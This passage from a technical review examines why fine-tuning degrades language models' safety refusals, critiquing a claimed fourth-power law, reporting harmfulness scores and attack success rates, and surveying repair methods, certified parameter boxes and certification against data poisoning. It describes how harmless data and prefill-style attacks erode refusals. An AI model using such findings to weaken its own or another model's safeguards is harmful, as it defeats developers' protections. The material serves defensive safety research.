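The first term pulls x towards 1, and the second pulls y towards x. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), which has no y component. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives:

| Step | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.049 | 0.119 |

The first step doesn't change the safety loss, but it makes x and y unequal, so the next gradient has a y component. Training eventually reaches (1, 1), where the safety loss is 50.

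The expansion predicts this. Hg is (−2, 1), so y grows as ½t², γ is 10, and the safety loss grows as 12.5t⁴. At t = 0.1 the predicted loss is 0.00125, while the exact value under gradient flow is 0.00103.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof starts from a lower bound on the safety loss:

safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½PΔθ‖² − C‖Δθ‖³

Along the training path, the first term grows as t⁴. The displacement grows as t, so the remainder, which is cubic in the displacement, grows as t³. At t = 0.01, t³ is 100 times as large as t⁴, so when t is small the right-hand side is negative and the bound is useless. The appendix writes the remainder as order t³ but concludes in the same line that the loss grows at least as t⁴, which doesn't follow. A later appendix relaxes one of the assumptions but keeps the same cubic term.

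When the overlap is exactly zero, meaning Fg = 0, the safety loss grows no faster than t⁴ at first, which partly justifies the exponent. KL divergence is zero at the starting model and never negative. A cubic term along g would change sign at the start and make the divergence negative on one side, so that term must be zero. The loss can grow more slowly than t⁴ because the set of safe parameters may curve in the same way as the path.

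For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the safety loss becomes 50(y − ½x²)². This is the KL divergence for a model whose output has mean 10(y − ½x²) and Gaussian noise of variance 1, when the intended mean is 0. F, λ and γ at the starting point are unchanged, and all three conditions hold with ε = 0. But the path closely follows the safe curve y = ½x², so the safety loss grows only as 12.5t⁶. At t = 0.1 it is about 120 times smaller than before. If the exact path replaced ½x², the model's safety would never change, even though it would meet every condition.

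Springer and colleagues consider how the sensitive subspace rotates as the parameters move, and in an appendix they add the requirement γ > ρ, where ρ bounds the effect of that rotation. The curved example has γ = 10 and ρ ≈ 20, so it doesn't meet this requirement. The main text describes rotation as only a minor correction, but the law is false without a requirement of this kind. The inequality in the appendix needs γ > 2ρ, not just γ > ρ.

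The fourth-power law also fails at very short times if the initial overlap is small but not zero. Ignoring higher-order terms, the proof bounds the Fisher-weighted distance below by ½γt² − √λ_max·εt, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. With γ = 10, λ_max = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is negative until t = 0.02. Fourth-power growth could then apply only within a window of training time, not from t = 0 as the paper claims.

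The formula also has a smaller error. The paper states the law as λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes F^½, so the λ is extra. Doubling F in the original example doubles both the safety loss and γ², but it quadruples λγ². The appendix's derivation ends with γ²t⁴. The λ would be correct if the coupling were defined as ‖PHg‖.

### How much is inevitable

Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, and elsewhere describe it as an intrinsic property of gradient-based fine-tuning. Even a repaired theorem would cover only an initial period of unknown length, and only models that meet the conditions. For example, this kind of drift does not occur if Hg has no component in the sensitive subspace. Developers would have to measure γ to tell whether a particular fine-tuning run is at risk.

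Adam can also move the parameters in a sensitive direction at the first step, even when the initial gradient is orthogonal to that direction, because it rescales each parameter's gradient. Suppose the sensitive direction is (2, −1) and the gradient is (1, 2). These are orthogonal, but Adam's first update moves both parameters by the same amount, along (−1, −1), which is not orthogonal to (2, −1).

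Four of the same researchers later described the result more cautiously. In an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write that fixed first-order protection "can fail" under their conditions. But they still call the conditions sufficient to guarantee degradation. The curved example contradicts this claim unless a requirement about rotation is added to the conditions.

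### What the experiments measured

To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell steeply. Part of this drop is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any behaviour. Only the decline within those 100 is evidence that safety depends on few directions.

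They also defined an overlap score, which applies the Fisher formula to the weight change that fine-tuning produced:

overlap score = ΔwᵀFΔw

Here Δw is the compressed change in one weight matrix. Without the compression, this would be twice the estimated KL divergence from changing that matrix alone.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Google's language model Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful). "Alpaca, selected" contains 100 ordinary examples that earlier researchers had chosen for having gradients similar to those of harmful data.

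| Training data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K maths | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
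| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their figures include two exceptions. LLaMA's score fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or maths. The effect of harmless data varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning on maths raised Qwen's score most of the way to the level it reached after explicitly harmful training, but barely affected LLaMA's.

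With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the financial, medical and explicitly harmful data and much lower for most of the harmless data. But the selected Alpaca examples scored much like the harmless datasets, even though training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test: LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, making the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or curvature coupling may matter more for LoRA.

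The paper presents the overlap score as a way to assess risk before deployment. But a developer can compute it only after fine-tuning is finished, when they could also test the model's refusals directly.

None of these experiments measured fourth-power growth. The harmfulness ratings come from the end of training, so they can't show how safety loss changed over time. A direct test would be to save checkpoints early in a run, measure the KL divergence on safety prompts at each one, and check whether the divergence rises 16-fold when t doubles.

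The team also did not measure γ, because they thought the necessary curvature calculation would take too much compute. Computing the full Hessian would, but γ needs only Hg. A developer can approximate Hg by taking a short step εg, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change in the gradient by ε. If the remaining eigenvalues of F are negligible, γ² is the average squared dot product between Hg and the log-probability gradients of the safety responses. This should be feasible for models of the size the team tested.

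### Changes in the late layers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measures how the Fisher matrix changes during fine-tuning. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until none of the 330 harmful requests in their test succeeded. They then trained each model on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised the attack success rate to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

The team also chose 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to the gradient of harmful data. On Llama, this lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% with random examples to 54.2% for one version of the model, but the rate remained above 52% for all three versions tested. Direct conflict with safety therefore made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it. Curvature drift would predict this result, but the result doesn't prove that drift was the cause, because a gradient can differ from a harmful one and still overlap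 with the sensitive subspace.

Like Springer and colleagues, the team found that safety depended on relatively few directions. In the original Llama model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Both figures used 100 inputs, so comparing them is a fairer test than looking at the safety spectrum alone. But refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which could explain some of the difference.

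Safety training made the largest eigenvalues about 100 times smaller in most layers, so the aligned model was much flatter than the original. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced them further in the middle layers. But in the last layer's down-projection, a matrix near the model's output, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

If those figures measure true sensitivity, a limit calculated before training would quickly become too loose. For a fixed KL divergence, the permitted displacement is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so an 11.2-fold increase in the eigenvalue shrinks the permitted displacement by a factor of 3.3.

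Lost refusals may partly explain the increase, though. The team measured gradients on fixed refusal answers, and these gradients grow as the model becomes less likely to give those answers. In the earlier model with one parameter z, the squared gradient of the log-probability of refusing is (1 − p)², where p is the refusal probability. It rises from 0.0001 to 0.25 as p falls from 99% to 50%.

According to the paper, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but this no longer triggers a refusal. As evidence, the team copied internal activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusing and complying, but this would be expected wherever the damage occurred, because only the conversion to token scores follows that layer. Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect, which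 is better evidence because it suggests that much of the damage occurs in the late layers.

Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. For one Llama model, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

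Methods that limit or flatten updates helped most in short runs. The team tested LoRA and ASAM, an optimiser that favours parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. For the Llama model with the most safety training, the attack success rates were:

| Method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

LoRA's low rank didn't prevent damage from building up as training continued.

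### Using curvature to repair a model

Curvature can also help undo damage after training. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) first observe that fine-tuning hardly changes the shape of the loss on harmful text. They varied Llama-3-8B's parameters along two directions and found that the curvature before and after fine-tuning differed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general instructions.

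This does not necessarily contradict the 11.2-fold increase in sensitivity, because Bach and colleagues measure difference by correlation, which ignores scale. If every curvature on their grid grew 11-fold, they would still find no difference. They also examined only two directions, and they measured the loss on harmful text rather than refusals.

Their repair raises the loss on harmful text while limiting any increase in the loss on the fine-tuning task. The basic update is

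Δθ = H_task⁻¹∇L_harm

where H_task is the Hessian of the task loss and L_harm is the loss on harmful text. As the inverse Fisher matrix does in natural gradient descent, the inverse Hessian shortens movement in the sensitive directions, which here are those where the task loss curves sharply.

Bach and colleagues apply this only to LoRA parameters. They estimate the inverse Hessian by recording how the gradient changes over a few trial steps, some of them on harmful text. They recompute this estimate before each of three repair updates. They tested three models after one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows what percentage of 382 harmful requests produced harmful answers. SaLoRA, another method, adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning.

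| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA | LoRA and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repaired models kept most of what they had learned, though Qwen's loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.4. The repair was less effective against attacks that supply the first few words of a compliant answer. These attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired Llama-3.1 model, compared with 78.4% after ordinary LoRA training and 47.4% before fine-tuning. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, training briefly on a few safety examples.

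### What a limit has to recompute

Several methods calculate a protected subspace only once. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) extracts it from the activations of a guard model, which screens text for harmful content, and holds it fixed throughout fine-tuning. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes its projection once from the aligned model and applies it to every weight update.

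In the original two-parameter example, projecting every update is enough to stop the bending. If the algorithm always removes the y component, y and the safety loss both stay at 0, however strong the curvature coupling is. Training then settles at x = ½, with a fine-tuning loss of 0.25. A fixed projection fails only when the sensitive directions change.

Suppose the safety loss is 50(y − ½x²)² and a task needs to move x from 0 to 1. The sensitive direction at the start is y, so a fixed projection keeps y at 0, and the safety loss reaches 12.5. If the algorithm instead recomputes the sensitive direction after every 0.1 of movement in x, y rises along with x and the final safety loss is only 0.125. The remaining loss builds up because each straight step moves slightly off the safe curve, y = ½x².

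*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* has a corresponding weakness when a layer's inputs change. Its projection is designed to keep weight changes from affecting the layer's output for the inputs that harmful prompts produced in the original model. If changes to earlier layers alter those inputs, the projection no longer guarantees the same output. The method adds a separate constraint on activations, which may reduce this problem.

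How often to recompute depends on how fast the sensitive subspace rotates. Springer and colleagues use a standard bound:

change in projection ≤ 2L_F‖Δθ‖/Λ

L_F is the most that F changes per unit of distance, and Λ is the gap between the smallest sensitive eigenvalue and the next one. Near the start of the curved example, both are about 100, so recomputing the subspace after every 0.05 of movement keeps its change below about 0.1. For a language model, a developer would have to estimate both constants. If the gap is small, the subspace can rotate quickly and the bound is of little use.

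Enforcing the limit also requires updating the eigenvalues, since a direction can become more sensitive without rotating. It also requires measuring the total KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts, because small errors left by each projection can add up. It doesn't require computing Hg, since each new gradient already reflects the bending so far, but Hg would be useful for predicting drift.

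Bach and colleagues needed about seven minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor for each curvature estimate, which covered only the LoRA parameters. At that rate, ten estimates during a fine-tuning run would add more than an hour.

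## Regions of parameters certified as safe

Before training starts, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a region around the starting model in which every setting of the parameters provably meets the requirement. They then keep the parameters inside that region during training. Unlike a limit based on the model's current sensitivity, the region does not have to be recomputed as the parameters change. This method establishes premises 2 and 3 together, without the constant K or any assumption about the new data. So far it has worked for small networks and for the last layers of larger ones.

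### Locally invariant domains

As before, φ scores the model on an example, with lower scores better, and δ is the highest acceptable average. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of parameter space that contains the starting parameters θ₀ and satisfies

average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ in T

The average is over all examples (x, y) that the original task could produce, weighted by how likely they are.

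Any procedure that receives a model and a dataset and returns new parameters can be made δ-safe by moving the result to the nearest point of T, or to any other point of T, whenever it lies outside T. The final parameters are then always in T, so their average score is at most δ. This proof requires no assumptions about the data or the algorithm, so it covers a dataset that an attacker wrote, any optimiser, and reinforcement learning as well as supervised training.

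The guarantee holds only if someone carries out the projection. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also have regulated products in mind, such as medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines allow planned updates to such software if the manufacturer can show beforehand that they are safe.

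The aim is to find a large domain, because the best model for the new task in a domain is at least as good as the best in any smaller domain it contains. For a sequence of tasks, the developer computes a domain for each task and keeps the parameters within the intersection of these domains.

### Interval propagation by hand

Certifying a region of arbitrary shape is intractable, so the practical method uses a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. Interval bound propagation then computes limits on the network's output that hold for every setting of the parameters in the box.

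Suppose a moderation filter has a single neuron, with score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and flags a comment when z is positive. The weights are (1, 0.5). An abusive comment with inputs (2, −1) scores 1.5, and a harmless one with inputs (−1, 1) scores −0.5, so the filter gets both right. Let each weight vary by 0.2 in either direction:

| | Abusive comment | Harmless comment |
|---|---|---|
| w₁x₁, with w₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | −1.2 to −0.8 |
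| w₂x₂, with w₂ from 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.7 to −0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Score z | 0.9 to 2.1 | −0.9 to −0.1 |

The first range is entirely positive and the second entirely negative, so every filter in the box gets both comments right.

In a deeper network, these ranges become the inputs to the next layer. A ReLU leaves the range 0.9 to 2.1 unchanged and turns −0.9 to −0.1 into 0. If the next weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the abusive comment's range becomes 0.81 to 2.31. With several classes, an example is certified only if the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

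Projection onto a box is simple because it can move each parameter back to its own limit separately. Suppose a training step would change the weights to (0.3, 0.9), which would give the abusive comment a score of −0.3 and let it through. Projection raises w₁ to 0.8 and lowers w₂ to 0.7. The score is then 0.9, the lower limit in the table.

### Growing the box

With equal sides, the box could be slightly larger. If each weight can vary by r, the abusive comment's lowest score is 1.5 − 3r and the harmless comment's highest is −0.5 + 2r. Both comments are classified correctly as long as r is below 0.25. Requiring only one of the two to be classified correctly would allow r up to 0.5, so a looser δ leaves more room to learn.

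For a real network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the limits with gradients. They maximise

size of the box + λ(δ − certified average of φ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The algorithm alternates between changing the box to increase this expression and adjusting λ. When the certified average exceeds δ, λ rises and pushes the box to shrink. When there is slack, λ falls and the box can grow. (The paper's printed update rules have both signs reversed for this expression.) A separate step keeps the original parameters inside the box.

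The search uses soft accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the right class, because accuracy itself changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The box it returns may therefore miss the requirement on actual accuracy, or may break the constraint slightly because the last gradient step went too far. To certify the finished box, the method propagates intervals through it once more and counts the examples that are certainly correct, and only this count supports the guarantee.

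A larger box is not always more useful. In the filter, a box with w₁ between 0.99 and 1,000 and w₂ between −1,000 and 0.51 also certifies both comments, but it excludes a task that needs w₁ = 0.8. In the experiments, the boxes were still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the ones that allowed the most learning had appeared early. The search had widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output and left the important weights almost no room to change. The remedy was to stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. During later training, the algorithm projects the weights onto the nearest box, or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

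### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition concerns every example the task could produce, but a developer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error this introduces. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and the sample has N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − β

true average ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra term is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012. To guarantee 85% accuracy, the box must have at least 86.2% accuracy on the sample. With 100 examples the term would be 0.12, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million examples. With Chebyshev's inequality, which the paper also gives, the term would be up to 0.022 at 10,000 examples.

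Hoeffding's inequality applies to one fixed quantity per example, but a box contains infinitely many models. Interval propagation solves this by computing a single worst-case score for each example over the whole box. Once the box is fixed, that score is fixed too, so one use of the inequality covers every model inside. The 5% risk also applies only once, however many updates follow, whereas the safe policy gradients described earlier add a new risk at every update.

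Using each example's own worst case makes the certificate pessimistic. Suppose a model has a single weight between −1 and 1, and it classifies one example correctly when the weight is above −0.5 and another when the weight is below 0.5. Every model in this range gets at least one of them right, so accuracy never falls below 50%. But each example is misclassified somewhere in the range, so the certified accuracy is 0%.

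The sample must also be independent of the choice of box. For example, a filter might classify a million equally common kinds of comment, with a separate parameter controlling its answer to each. A sample of 10,000 comments includes at most 1% of these kinds. A search that uses this sample to choose the box can fix the parameters for those kinds and leave all the others free. Every model in the resulting box classifies the whole sample correctly, but some get 99% of all comments wrong. A fresh sample would reveal this, because the box's certified accuracy on it would be about 1%.

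A developer therefore needs one set of data to find the box and another to certify it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but the algorithm in their appendix uses the same data to train the first model and to find its box. If the final certificate also uses that data, the 0.012 correction does not make it valid.

Saving several boxes weakens the guarantee slightly. The learner may end up in any of them, so all the certificates must hold at once, which requires replacing ln(1/β) with ln(k/β) for k boxes. The Split-MNIST experiments saved a box every 20 iterations for 200 iterations. With ten boxes, the correction at 10,000 examples rises from 0.012 to 0.016.

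### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak et al., 2022) had already used certified boxes to stop networks forgetting. Its algorithm, InterContiNet, trains the centre of a box on the first task, then shrinks the sides until the certified accuracy is high enough. Each later task's box must fit inside the previous one. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, and the setting required the box to keep 95% of that. Accuracy on that task's training data could then never fall below about 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%).

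They tested it on standard image sets divided into five tasks of two classes each. In the task setting, the network is given the pair of classes that each image belongs to. In the domain setting, it is not given the pair and outputs one of two answers, such as odd or even. In the class setting, it chooses among all ten classes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after the last task. LwF (Learning without Forgetting) penalises changes in the model's outputs on the new data. EWC stands for elastic weight consolidation.

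| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, domain | CIFAR-10, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 15.6 |
| EWC | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 11.8 |
| LwF | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 93.0 | 77.0 | 13.9 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 19.1 |

InterContiNet performed about as well as EWC or better, and it also provided a guarantee. LwF usually performed better still, which fits the earlier evidence that limiting change in behaviour works better than limiting change in parameters.

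Wołczyk and colleagues compute the guarantee on the training data without correcting for sampling error, so it doesn't extend to new data. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using running averages, because later training changes those averages in ways the box doesn't cover.

InterContiNet searches for a box that meets the threshold, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest such box. They also criticise InterContiNet as numerically unstable, noting that its learning rates ranged from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. On two MNIST tasks, their method took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to find the box, and ordinary training took 16.

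### Results for locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five tasks. They used a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and averaged results over 100 runs. In the task-incremental setting, every method preserved accuracy on earlier tasks. In the harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but their method remained competitive, and its certificates were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's.

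The main difficulty was premise 4, room to learn. In a two-task version of the class setting, a network confined to the basic box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task before computing the box raised this to 0.39. Using a small sample of the second task's data to identify the weights it would need, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised accuracy to 0.73. Freezing 95% left too few weights to train, and accuracy fell to 0.07 or less. These figures are averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The improvement to 0.73 requires knowing roughly what the next task will be, although the safety guarantee does not.

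Keeping old data also gives the parameters more room to change. When the network falls short of a target accuracy, a variant of the method uses stored examples from earlier tasks to compute a new box around the current parameters. In the class setting, this variant with 15,000 stored examples outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old data.

The Split-CIFAR10 experiment used ResNet18, a larger image network. The team trained the whole network on the first task, then updated only its final linear layer, though an appendix describes the updated part as a small multilayer classifier. The certificate holds for the complete network only because everything before that part stays fixed. In the domain setting, the method was consistently more accurate than the baselines, though its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved. All methods performed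 poorly in the class setting.

The experiments closest to AI safety concerned hate speech. Embedding models from five companies, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turned each comment into a fixed list of numbers. The team trained one linear layer on these numbers to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, and computed a box that preserved the layer's macro accuracy. This measure averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless comments, so a filter that flags nothing scores only 50%. The team then updated the layer on five other datasets, including one of hateful emoji use.

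Every combination of model and dataset had a nontrivial certified minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, and the actual accuracy after the update was higher. Some updates lost a little accuracy on the new dataset, while others matched or beat the baseline. The baseline always used M2-BERT, a small embedding model, so a better result may reflect better embeddings. A second experiment adapted a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. Its certificates were also nontrivial, and its accuracy was close to that of an EWC baseline.

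### Why this does not reach a language model's refusals

These experiments certify classification accuracy, and those that use language models certify one linear layer on top of a frozen model. None certifies that a whole language model will keep refusing harmful requests.

The definition could cover some refusals. If a model always chooses its most probable next token, it produces a stored 20-token refusal exactly when it classifies 20 tokens correctly in a row. A developer could in principle certify this for a set of harmful prompts, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not try it. If only the final layer could change, the calculation would be much like the one for the hate-speech filter, but the model would have little room to learn.

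The other layers are hard to certify because interval bounds loosen with depth. Suppose two units both copy the filter's score for the abusive comment, which lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation does not track that the two values are equal, so it returns a range of −1.2 to 1.2.

Uncertainty grows quickly through wide layers. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and random weights of standard deviation 0.032, which roughly preserves the size of a signal, the absolute values of the weights into one unit add up to about 25. An uncertainty of 0.01 in every input can therefore become 0.25 in the output. Three such layers multiply the uncertainty by about 16,000, although inactive ReLUs reduce this. Changes to early layers pass through the most later layers, so the sides of the box for early-layer parameters have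 to be extremely short. In a deep enough network, this effectively freezes all but the last few layers.

Language models add attention, and their activation functions often aren't monotonic, although the basic method assumes they are. Even a certificate that overcame these difficulties would cover only prompts from the same distribution as the sample, so it would not cover an attacker's unusual prompts.

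### Reinforcement learning in a grid world

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the same method to reinforcement learning, where a sample of states from the old policy may no longer be representative after an update. They therefore list every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice, together with the actions that are safe there. This list doesn't depend on the policy. They then compute a box in which every policy's most probable action is safe in all the listed states, and clip the parameters back into the box after every PPO update.

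Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no finite-sample correction. However, someone must be able to write the list, which is feasible for the two small grid worlds tested, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple. In those tests, the policies learned new tasks while remaining provably safe on the original one, whereas EWC sometimes lost the safe behaviour. The guarantee covers only the original task, so if the new task has holes in different places, it does not apply to them. It also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action.

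### Every parameter value that training could reach

A locally invariant domain is a set of parameters that satisfy a given requirement. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead bound the parameters that a training run could produce. They assume that the developer knows the dataset, but that an attacker may have altered up to n examples in each batch. Their method, abstract gradient training, keeps a box that contains every parameter setting the run could have reached so far. At each step it bounds the gradient over the whole box and every permitted alteration, then moves and widens the box accordingly.

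If the final box lies inside a locally invariant domain, the trained model is safe without any projection. But the box can grow very fast. Take one parameter θ and the average of ½(θ − y)² over a batch of ten labels y. The attacker may shift one label per batch by up to 1 in either direction, which moves the average label by up to 0.1. With η = 0.1, the range of θ grows as follows:

| Steps | Width of the true range | Width of the computed range |
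|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2,756 |

Gradient descent pulls high and low values of θ towards the same target, so the true range stops growing. The range computed by interval arithmetic keeps growing because it combines the lowest θ with the gradient at the highest. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly report that useful guarantees often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. A larger batch dilutes the effect of the altered examples, so with 100 labels instead of ten, every width in the table would be a tenth as large.

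In one test, researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a retinal-scan classifier on a disease it had not seen before, with 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. On MNIST, an older defence that combines the votes of 3,000 separately trained models gave guarantees at least as strong as those from abstract gradient training in every case, but it required far more computation. Abstract gradient training usually takes less than twice as long as normal training.

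*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the removal and replacement of training examples. It also tightens the bounds with mixed-integer programming, a slower but more exact form of optimisation.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses these boxes to estimate how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. The boxes bound how much the loss on any example could change if one training example were replaced. The theorem must also consider other datasets, and it discounts those that differ from the actual one in k examples by a factor e^(−bk), where b is a constant fixed in advance. With 10,000 examples, b = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most 3.9 times the largest discounted change. The bound needs no held-out sample, but it describes the average gap over all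 training sets of that size, not the gap for a particular model. The largest experiments use classification layers on top of large language models, the same scale as the hate-speech tests.

### The smallest edit that enforces a constraint

Provable editing finds the smallest parameter change that gives a model a property it lacks, whereas a locally invariant domain is the largest region in which the model keeps a property it already has. Suppose the filter gives a new abusive comment with inputs (1, −3) a score of −0.5, and the developer wants it to score at least 0.1. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount t adds 4t to the score, so t = 0.15 is enough. No other edit reaches 0.1 with a smaller maximum weight change.

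In a ReLU network, an edit can switch units on or off, which makes the exact problem very hard. An earlier method, APRNN, avoids this by requiring each unit to stay on or off as it was before the edit for the inputs concerned. If it also restricts which weights can change, the output becomes a linear function of the edited parameters, and linear programming can find the smallest edit of that kind. This edit is certain to satisfy the constraint, but a smaller one that switches a unit might exist. Another method, PREPARED, also relaxes the problem to a linear program. Both methods can enforce a constraint on the output throughout a region of inputs, not just at listed points.

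In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) extend APRNN's approach to constraints on the network's gradient with respect to its input, which describes how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to imitate a function whose slope has known limits. The trained network broke those limits at a rate of 4.3%. Editing it with their method, ProGrad, reduced that rate to 0% and the mean squared error from 0.0043 to 0.0001. They also edited Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models so that a standard gradient-based explanation of the model's answer would match a reference. ProGrad can handle models of this size because its edits can be limited to the last few layers and because it constrains the model only at listed inputs.

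Keeping such an edit small is a reasonable way to limit side effects, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. A certified box can provide that guarantee. The edited filter's weights, (1.15, 0.35), lie inside the box from the first example, so it still classifies the original two comments correctly. If the developer wanted the new comment to score at least 0.5, the smallest edit would move the weights to (1.25, 0.25), outside the box. Projection would return them to (1.2, 0.3), where the comment scores only 0.3. The filter would still classify both original comments correctly at (1.25, 0.25), so a larger box would allow the full edit.

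## The chance that training passes through an unsafe region

If training never leaves a certified box, every model along the way is safe. Nobody can yet certify such a box for a whole language model, so developers test the finished model instead. But a run can pass through unsafe parameters and still end with a safe model. This matters if the run stops early, if someone uses a saved intermediate model, or if the model acts during training, as it does in reinforcement learning with access to tools.

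*Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) bounds the probability that a model is in an unsafe region at a given moment of training.

### Training as Langevin dynamics

Real training gets its randomness from small batches. Oberman's model replaces this with random noise added to each gradient step:

θ_new = θ − η∇f(θ) + σ√η·ξ

Here ξ contains an independent standard normal number for each parameter, and σ sets the noise level. Time t is η times the number of steps taken. As η shrinks, the path approaches Langevin dynamics, a continuous random motion that drifts toward lower loss.

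The failure region A is the set of parameters whose behaviour the developer wants to avoid. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of θ_t settles to an equilibrium whose density is proportional to e^(−2f(θ)/σ²), so parameters with high loss f(θ) are rare at equilibrium. The equilibrium probability of being in A, π(A), describes the end of a long training run.

Oberman's one-dimensional example shows why π(A) isn't enough. Let the loss be ½θ² and σ² = 2, so that the equilibrium is a standard normal distribution. Training starts at 10, and the failure region runs from 4 to 6. At time t, θ has a normal distribution with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t):

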